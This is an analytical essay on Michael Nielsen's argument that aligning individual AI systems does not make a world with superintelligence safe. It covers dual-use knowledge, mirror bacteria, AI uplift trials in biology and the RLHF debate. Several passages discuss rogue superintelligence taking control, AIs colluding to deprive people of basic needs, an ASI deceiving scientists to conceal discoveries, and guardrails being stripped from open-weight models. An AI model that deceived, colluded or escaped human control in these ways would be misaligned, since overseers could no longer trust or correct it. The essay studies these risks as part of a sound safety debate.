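# Michael Nielsen's "ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal"

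## The essay, its author and its central concepts

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* is the text of a talk on artificial superintelligence and human extinction. Nielsen, a physicist, put it online on 14 April 2025. After a friend, Andy Matuschak, asked him for the best critiques of it, he added a long postscript on 3 June 2025 that tried to provide them. His thesis is that the basic danger of superintelligent machines is the power they confer, whether people or the machines end up wielding it. He concludes that keeping the machines under control is a subsidiary goal, and that much of the current work on it makes catastrophe more likely.

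Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. He excludes tasks where "better" has no clear meaning and tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses. Existential risk strictly means the risk of human extinction, but he also uses the term for catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its makers or users intend and refuse what they consider unsafe. Much of that work responds to the fear that humans will lose control of an ASI, which would then pursue its own goals without humans being able to stop it. Nielsen finds loss of control plausible. He objects when people summarize his view as "misuse, not rogue AI", because he regards both as cases of one problem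 and thinks that what people do about one strongly affects the other.

Nielsen worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the late 1990s. Between 2011 and 2015 he concentrated on AI and wrote a book about neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. In *Which Future?*, the text of a later talk, Nielsen (2026) says that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, both credit the book with helping to get them involved. He took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural nets and declined any further involvement. He writes that existential risk was one of his reasons, but not the only one, and that it seemed quite some way off at the time.

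His serious doubts came in the following years. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis during which he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book offline. He is not naturally pessimistic, though. In an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, he recalled growing up in Australia amid predictions of nuclear winter and a vanishing ozone layer, then watching the world agree on a treaty that let the ozone layer recover. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster".

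### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen begins the April talk by asking why distinguished scientists and technologists hold opposite views on whether ASI could end humanity. He finds it too glib to attribute the disagreement to self-interest, a common explanation in which the worried want publicity and the dismissive want to get rich. Several of the worried gave up fortunes they could have made building AI, and the dismissive have a stronger interest in staying alive than in making money.

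Nielsen's own answer is that nobody has a good model of the problem, and people differ in how far they trust bad ones. He compares this with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because each believed a different toy (drastically simplified) model. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. He says thinking about ASI is still at the toy-model stage. The comparison slightly favours people who worry about ASI, since Arrhenius turned out to be right. Many alarms based on simple models proved wrong, and Nielsen himself cites the "population bomb". He also concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because physicists can model a climate in detail, whereas an ASI is by definition cleverer than whoever is modelling it.

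Better evidence may be slow to arrive. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. The most convincing argument would be a detailed route to extinction, and publishing one would create danger. A strong enough argument would lead people to change course and so prevent what it predicted. And finding a route that a human can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. He points out that these obstacles hamper the case for scepticism as much as the case for concern.

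So people rely on intuition about what is physically possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) traces such intuitions to professional training. Physicists and chemists, unlike most economists, have seen many cases in which simple ingredients turned out to hold enormous power. But expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

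This has some merit, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because specialists in the same field are also divided. Nielsen reports that some biologists he talks to are sceptical that AI will design viruses to order, while others are eager for it. He also sets self-interest aside as an explanation at first, but by the end of the talk he says that capital "reshapes people", bringing their beliefs into line with what companies need in the short term. The two positions are compatible if money shapes what people sincerely believe, but the disagreement is then less purely intellectual than his opening suggests.

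### The argument in four steps

Nielsen proceeds by scenario and objection, beginning with a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI for help in starting a pandemic. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics underlies semiconductors and much of molecular biology, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen sees no way of having had the benefits alone.
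2. ASI speeds up the discovery of such knowledge, including the dangerous part, and puts it within reach of people who now lack the expertise and resources.
3. Aligning single systems does not contain the danger, because other people can strip out a model's guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) or build a model without any.
4. Alignment work hastens ASI by making AI products more attractive, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for ChatGPT. Meanwhile the kinds of safety that markets neglect, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, stay scarce.

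The objection Nielsen respects most is to the second step. Humanity has usually let innovation proceed and dealt with problems as they appeared. For every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, existing institutions have largely overcome the early faults of thousands of other inventions, so we might expect the same of ASI. Nielsen agrees that this approach will keep working in the short term. But he thinks institutions can adapt only if capabilities grow slowly enough, and he expects ASI to produce sudden jumps. A reader who expects gradual progress has good reason to reject this step.

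The fourth step is the contentious one among people who already worry about AI. Someone can accept the first three and still think alignment is worth doing as one necessary part of a larger job. Nielsen agrees that safe ASI requires aligned ASI, but he objects that alignment is advancing without the rest of that job.

Nielsen's conclusion also requires a premise beyond the first two steps, that at least one technology not yet invented is too destructive and too hard to defend against for the world as it is now organised. Without this premise, faster discovery of dual-use knowledge would increase the power both to help and to harm, but the harm would not necessarily become uncontrollable.

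### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The premise has a name and a careful formulation, both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no one can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. Put more exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

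- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit forbidden acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism gets states to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

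Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A "recipe for ruin", a term Nielsen introduced in 2023, is a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. In the April talk he asks whether any such recipe could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. He equates the existence of one with what Bostrom called a vulnerable world, which isn't quite right, because Bostrom's concept is broader. The closest match is the first of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, "easy nukes", where small groups become able to cause mass destruction. Even for this type, Bostrom considers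 both how difficult the attack is and how much harm it does. Civilization may well survive if five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small bomb, but it probably won't if the same effort yields a biological agent that kills billions. His other three types don't require the technology to be cheap or easy to use. In one, powerful states have a reason to strike first. In another, a great many people are tempted into slightly damaging acts that add up to a disaster. In the last, a technology carries a hidden hazard that surprises its inventors.

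The postscript of June 2025 partly corrects this. Nielsen acknowledges that Bostrom's version doesn't require a cheap recipe, only some technology, perhaps an expensive and difficult one, "that inevitably ends humanity". He is right about the cost and difficulty, but the quoted phrase overstates Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom sets his threshold far below extinction and has a separate variant of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. He also says that the devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition, not that it is inevitable, and writes that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed". Nielsen had copied the full definition into his notes of December 2023, so this looks like loose wording rather than a misreading.

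Still, restoring the missing clause would help Nielsen's argument. If policing and global governance can make a vulnerable world survivable, then institutions are worth the effort, which is roughly what Nielsen concludes (though Bostrom has in mind policing on a scale that alarms Nielsen). Using Bostrom's wider version would also let Nielsen drop an assumption. He admits in the postscript that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive and so won't count as a recipe for ruin, which means he has to assume that cheap ones will follow. Bostrom's hypothesis already covers an expensive technology that rival powers rush to build.

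By February 2026, Nielsen preferred to treat the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. He writes in *Which Future?* that in 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten everyone, though this took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026 bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. Vulnerability depends on surroundings as well as inventions. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune.

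### Mirror bacteria and simple nuclear weapons

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, but Nielsen offers some candidates. Two of them illustrate what keeps a dangerous idea from causing a disaster.

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, for example, and their proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune systems might not fight it off, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. In December 2024, an international group of scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*. The warning set off a wider debate, which the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) takes as its starting point.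 Many researchers who had been working towards mirror life joined the warning and publicly gave up the work.

As of November 2026 mirror life does not exist, and scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years, according to Glickstein and colleagues (2026) in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying, although the EU, the US and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The current dispute is over where research should stop, since individual mirror molecules may make good medicines. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, in a brief available from United Nations University, rate the risk from such molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". They also warn that continued progress could make mirror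 life cheaper to create and let a wider range of people attempt it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) is a plan for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life. Its researchers consider secrecy infeasible and want the United States to work with China.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, doubts the danger of mirror bacteria, although he has the background that, on Nielsen's account, ought to make it vivid. He told Scientific American, for *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. Some of those who signed the warning say in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that compelling evidence of safety would change their minds.

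A project that would take specialists a decade or more is not a recipe for ruin. It could become one if something made the work much easier, as Nielsen expects ASI to do. But the episode also gives his opponents some support. Scientists identified the danger before anyone could create it, and a research community held back largely by agreement, which is better than waiting for the first accident. That restraint might not survive once thousands of outsiders had the means to do the work.

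Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Nielsen's explanation is that fissile material, the fuel of a bomb, remains scarce and that the nuclear states control it fairly well. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2019, and no group outside a government was believed ever to have had one. Nielsen does not think that easily made bombs would by themselves end humanity, but he fears that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors would eventually end up in a major nuclear exchange.

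This is the essay's best evidence that a society can live with dangerous knowledge, as long as using it requires something rare that governments can guard. Nielsen doubts that AI has an equivalent. He observes in his 2023 notes that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, which spread, and that the computing power needed to run them keeps getting cheaper.

### From "torn" to opposed

In September 2023 Nielsen called himself "genuinely torn" over what he described as an "alignment dilemma". Hands-on work with real systems may be humanity's only chance of learning to build safe ones, but it also makes AI more attractive to customers and investors, and so may hasten a bad outcome for little gain in safety. By April 2025 he was calling such work ultimately counterproductive if dual-use knowledge is the fundamental problem. In June he wrote that at the margin it "almost never" makes sense to work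 on safety that the market already supplies, a category in which he puts most alignment. He added that he believed many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he desperately hoped he was wrong. In February 2026 he restated the goal as one for a whole civilization, with the alignment of AI systems as one part of it, an idea he had first sketched in December 2023. His view of the problem changed much less than his conclusion about alignment work, since he already held in 2023 that such work speeds up AI and that guardrails are easy to remove. By 2025 he was relying on the economic argument that companies will always find people to do the alignment work they need, so one more idealist adds little. This argument seems to have settled the dilemma for him.

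## Why aligning each system may not make the world safe

Even if companies can always find people to do their alignment work, as Nielsen says, that work could still be what saves everyone. So he needs a separate argument that well-behaved AI systems would not remove the danger. That argument starts from the connection between useful and dangerous knowledge.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen uses a biological example to explain the connection. Some gene therapies use modified viruses. To improve them, researchers have to learn what controls a virus's spread, its ability to evade the immune system and its rate of lethal side effects. Someone who can change one of these properties in one direction can often change it in the other. Nielsen regards this understanding as neither good nor bad in itself, and the more of it an AI model of biology captures, the better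 the model works.

Nielsen admits in a footnote that the dial metaphor doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction rather than on adjusting a quantity. For them he relies on the broader claim that basic knowledge, such as quantum mechanics, comes before all its applications. He thinks it is an empirical question about our universe whether deeper understanding does more good than harm. Both points are hard to dispute, but they prove less than they may seem to, because two applications can share a theory and still need very different materials, money and engineering. Nuclear weapons, for example, are rare even though physics textbooks are widely available.

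### Who decides what a model refuses

A developer might let a model learn everything and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen objects that learning about the world and refusing dangerous requests are very different targets. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with an objective standard, while guardrails depend on agreement about which truths are too dangerous to share, and people don't agree. He quotes Elon Musk's call for a "TruthGPT", and expects militaries, open-source groups and idealists who prize truth to set different limits from the makers of consumer chatbots. He concludes that it is "intrinsically far easier" to build unrestricted systems than aligned ones. Adding guardrails to one company's model therefore doesn't stop another company from building a model without them.

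Even companies with respectable motives may want models with fewer safeguards. The Arc Institute trained its biological model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Gene therapy companies need to work with such viruses, so they have a good reason to want a model trained on them. People can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

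Nielsen wrote in April 2025 that national militaries seemed unlikely to accept sanitised models. Less than a year later, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were publicly disputing limits on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. In March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

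A divided appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), noted that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court will probably rehear the case, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels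 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Nielsen was right that a powerful customer would want different limits from the developer's. The dispute is weaker evidence that unrestricted systems are easy to get. It was about contract terms, not which truths a model will reveal, and the Pentagon ended up excluding Claude instead of getting it without limits. Perhaps more telling, a government treated a developer's control over its own model as a threat, because a general may consider a system unreliable even if Anthropic considers it aligned.

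### Does the asymmetry hold?

Alignment includes making a system follow instructions as well as making it refuse harmful ones, but Nielsen's asymmetry is only about the refusals. The builder of an unrestricted ASI can skip those but must still make it obey somebody. If a doomsday cult's ASI ignores its instructions, the cult can't use it as a weapon, though the ASI may still cause a catastrophe the cult didn't plan. If obedience is very hard to achieve in a superintelligence, it is hard for cults and armies too. The clear target of understanding reality doesn't help them achieve it, because a system can understand the world very well without obeying anyone.

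Nielsen could answer with his own observation that others can easily repurpose the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones, and more cheaply. If alignment researchers work out how to make an ASI obey, and the method gets out, they will have solved the hard part for everyone, including the people they fear. This is a better argument than the claim that unrestricted systems are easier to build, because it requires only that other people can copy obedience once someone has achieved it. But it is awkward for him, because a group that copied the capabilities and failed to make the system obey could release a rogue system, which is a reason to want good alignment methods to spread.

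Unrestricted systems might arrive later than restricted ones, even if they might be easier to build. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and a developer can use that interval to help defenders first. Anthropic did so in April 2026. It restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). In November it released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

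Releasing the model in two versions fits Nielsen's view of dual use, since the people who protect networks and develop medicines want abilities that the company won't give everyone. But the company limits access based on who is asking as well as what they ask, an option he hardly considers. This approach is a little like guarding fissile material, and it works as long as the company keeps its model's weights to itself and no rival offers an equally capable model to everyone.

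A lead of some months over open-weight models helps defenders more in some fields than in others. An attacker needs only a good enough model, and open-weight models will eventually reach any given level, so the lead helps only if defenders use it to prepare. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it. Defences against a pandemic take far longer, and here Nielsen seems right that society-wide defence moves only as fast as institutions do.

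### What AI has done for novices in the laboratory

Sharmake, commenting on a copy of Nielsen's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that any plausible technology apart from biotechnology, and maybe nanotechnology, could be a recipe for ruin. Even on that view, the risk depends a lot on whether AI lets untrained people do dangerous biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). That result did not show whether a novice could use such answers in a laboratory.

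The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random had access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or a list of materials.

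Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8 per cent to 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a useful benefit or a modest hindrance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

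AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the models alone often did better than novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

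The need for bench skills that no text can convey only partly explains the trial's result, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA, a purely computational problem, before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

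The trial is good evidence that AI had not yet made this kind of work easy by the middle of 2025. But it is not evidence that guardrails work, because the safety classifiers were off. Inexperience and bad advice held the novices back, and the advice is improving. Nielsen predicts that safety will depend more and more on guardrails as models get better, and repeating the trial with current models would test this much more directly. A trial with trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked, would also be useful.

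### Loss of control as a special case

Nielsen sees a rogue ASI as another case of the same problem, too much destructive power in one place. Some sceptics say nobody will build machines with their own interests and a drive for power. He answers that companion bots, trading systems and military robots all work "better", at least commercially, when they have more agency. Others say people would never hand machines that much power, and he replies with the example of Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed.

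Nielsen has practical reasons for treating loss of control as a special case. People who find rogue machines implausible may dismiss existential risk altogether, and he sees this in the irritation of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is otherwise sympathetic to such concerns. People who find them plausible may decide that keeping control is the whole task. In the postscript, he compares this with an excellent swimmer who hopes to make the Olympic team and, noticing that their arms are weak, makes arm strength the goal. Stronger arms are probably necessary, but pursuing strength blindly helps for a while and then starts to harm the swimming. Alignment is like arm strength in this comparison, and the real goal is a world that is safe with ASI in it.

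The swimming analogy makes it easy to go from thinking that alignment work isn't enough to thinking that it's harmful. Most alignment researchers accept that it isn't enough. Nielsen says they usually tell him that of course the world needs governance and policy as well. Too much arm training hurts a swimmer, so the comparison holds only if alignment work itself does some harm. Nielsen thinks it does, by bringing ASI sooner. If he is wrong about that, the analogy supports only the point that alignment work needs to be accompanied by other work.

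A commenter on the forum LessWrong agrees with Nielsen that whether humans can control ASI may not determine whether it is dangerous, but argues that it does determine what they should do about it. If control is possible, companies and countries should coordinate ASI's development. If it isn't, they might have to pause, try to make ASI benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside machines that direct themselves. This seems right, but the commenter understates the problem. Machines that go rogue and machines that people misuse need opposite remedies, even if both dangers come from excessive power, as Nielsen says. People would want perfect obedience from a machine that might go rogue, but not from one that belongs to a doomsday cult.

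Another LessWrong commenter thinks that rogue AI could kill everyone without any special technology. Robots much like today's could gradually take over more of the infrastructure, and then the AIs running them could collude to deprive people of basic needs. The commenter expects Nielsen to reply that AI itself is then the dangerous technology, but finds this unconvincing because "vulnerable world" usually means a world that somebody could destroy with few resources. Nielsen does use the idea that way, though Bostrom's version also allows for expensive technologies. The scenario is still a problem for Nielsen's priorities, because aligning the AIs would address it directly and controls on laboratories would do nothing to prevent it.

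Nielsen is also unclear about how much alignment he thinks is possible. In June 2025 he wrote in a footnote that "to achieve the goal of safe ASI we need aligned ASIs". In February 2026 he called powerful and stably aligned AI systems "an oxymoron". Taken literally, the two statements together mean that ASI can never be safe for long. Yet in the 2026 essay he keeps technical alignment as part of the goal, on the grounds that nobody wants AI systems going rogue. He probably means that a company can align its own system, but that this won't last because other people will loosen the guardrails or build systems without them. If so, "oxymoron" is the wrong word, because his argument is about what people are likely to do, not about a contradiction in terms, and better institutions could change what people do.

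### A single aligned superintelligence

The argument from proliferation depends on the assumption that several parties will have an ASI. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised the possibility of a singleton, an organisation or AI system powerful enough to prevent rivals from arising. In that case, for better or worse, "alignment is the goal", Byrnes wrote, contrary to the essay's title. Nielsen replied that he had never denied that alignment was a goal, only that it was the primary one, and that he expects it always to be well supplied. He added that the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer while also making one less likely, and that the issue is "genuinely very complicated".

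This doesn't really answer Byrnes. Under a singleton, nobody is left to remove the guardrails or build an unguarded competitor, so nearly everything depends on what the singleton is trying to do. Whether the world needs one more alignment researcher is a separate question. Nielsen gives a better reply elsewhere in the postscript, where he describes a single organisation with an aligned ASI rising to "totalitarian dominance". That doesn't refute Byrnes's conditional claim either, but it gives a reason to prevent a singleton as well as to align it.

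In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Chris Leong sees an aligned ASI as the only lasting solution, because the defensive programmes that Nielsen favours are imperfect and can only provide more time. Leong thinks an aligned ASI, if one is possible, could do better than any human institution and keep the world safe permanently. Matrice Jacobine, who had posted the essay there, referred Leong to LessWrong for an answer. That answer is that an ASI aligned in such a strong sense would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would obviously oppose it, so solving the technical problem would more likely produce an ASI that serves a state or a corporation.

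A further reply in that thread calls this too strong. The ASI could have instructions to preserve existing institutions, and might only give advice or step in to prevent existential risks. Or a few countries could develop it under an agreement that let the United Nations send observers. These arrangements are possible, but governments and companies that each hoped to own the ASI would have to negotiate them before it existed. Leong's solution therefore seems to need much of the governance that Nielsen is asking for.

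Another LessWrong commenter suggests aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The commenter argues that an ASI should be able to foresee dangers because people often have. They conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew about fission, and they are already worried about mirror life. Nielsen gives a counterexample in *Which Future?*, though not in reply to this comment. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert. An ASI would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The bigger problem is that the principle constrains only the systems that have it, so the proposal works only if everyone adopts it or one system can enforce it on the rest.

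Such a system might not be pleasant to live under. In *Alignment is confinement*, on the blog Interfluidity, Steve Randy Waldman takes up Nielsen's point about dual use and asks what an ASI devoted to human welfare would do with a discovery that could also cause mass death. It might well decide to conceal the discovery, and even deceive people to make them less likely to find it themselves. It would be managing human abilities instead of extending them. Because people value their independence, it might also let them believe they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. Waldman thinks people would end up as well-kept pets.

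The picture is bleak partly because Waldman imagines an ASI that maximises welfare in every respect. An ASI that only blocked technologies capable of killing billions would leave people much freer, just as a state can ban nerve gas without running its citizens' lives. But it would still have to keep some discoveries from people, and perhaps mislead scientists who came close to making them. Those scientists would have no obvious way to check that it was hiding only what it had to.

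## Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Nielsen thinks alignment work brings ASI sooner by making AI a better business. Alignment makes a model do what customers want and stops it from embarrassing its maker in front of journalists and officials. Such a model sells well and attracts investors, whose money the company and its rivals spend on more capable models. Governments and the people building defences don't speed up to match, so they have less time to prepare.

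In 2023 Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. He also thought AI safety people were wrong to treat "capabilities" and "alignment" as separate kinds of work, because most practical alignment research is capabilities research too.

Nielsen's main example is a pair of chatbots, Tay and ChatGPT. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. People could also get ChatGPT to say terrible things, but it took more effort, which Nielsen attributes to alignment work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he writes, newspapers would still mention AI only occasionally, on their inside pages. He is probably exaggerating, because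 the models behind ChatGPT were also far more capable than anything available in 2016, and people would have noticed that even if the chatbot had been offensive.

This is the basis for Nielsen's charge that many alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he hopes he is just being "an ignorant boor". The charge holds only if these people sped up AI and the time everyone else lost as a result matters more than whatever safety they added.

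### What markets pay for

Nielsen calls most alignment work market-supplied safety, meaning safety that companies provide because customers, investors or governments reward it fairly soon. His example is aviation. After several Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, their maker strengthened the cabins. Over the last 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen recalls asking the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could do anything. He chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but which airlines won't install because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strongly the market demands safety, since so little remained to improve. It also shows that the market doesn't supply safety measures that passengers won't accept.

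Markets give companies a reason to make products safe when customers are harmed by failures and can see what caused them. That incentive is weak when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen uses the term "non-market safety" for the safety that companies have little reason to provide in these cases. He expects preventing many of ASI's harms to require this kind of safety, because dangerous abilities can go unnoticed in a model for years and no single company will be clearly to blame. For example, a company that designs drugs with AI will take credit for the drugs, but it probably won't take responsibility if somebody uses another firm's model, built on the same know-how, to design a prion (an infectious protein).

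Government policy can change which kinds of safety the market supplies. Aviation is safe partly because regulators certify aircraft and investigate crashes, which makes carelessness expensive for airlines. A law that made AI companies pay for harm to third parties would give them a financial reason to provide some of the safety that the market doesn't supply now. So when Nielsen says that the market supplies alignment, he is describing incentives under current policy.

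He also believes that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies serves their business goals, although he gives no figures. He mentions one partial exception, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, whose safety training is tuned differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Musk may want customers who like an edgier product, or he may be willing to lose money to change social norms.

### The dispute over RLHF

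In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had first written about the approach in 2015, when most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study its deeper problems, such as what to do when humans can't tell whether an action is good.

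This history doesn't fit Nielsen's account very well. He writes that Tay's failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive to develop techniques like RLHF. But Christiano was writing about the idea before Tay existed, and he says his team worked on it before it mattered much commercially. People worried about safety supplied RLHF first, and companies adopted it later. That counts against the claim that the market supplied it from the start, but it makes the charge of acceleration more plausible, because companies got a useful technique earlier than they would have developed it themselves.

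Christiano agrees that he sped up AI progress a little. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it was worth money.

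Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of this effect, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had offered the earlier models mainly to software developers. The underlying model had also improved, and the public hadn't noticed how good such models already were.

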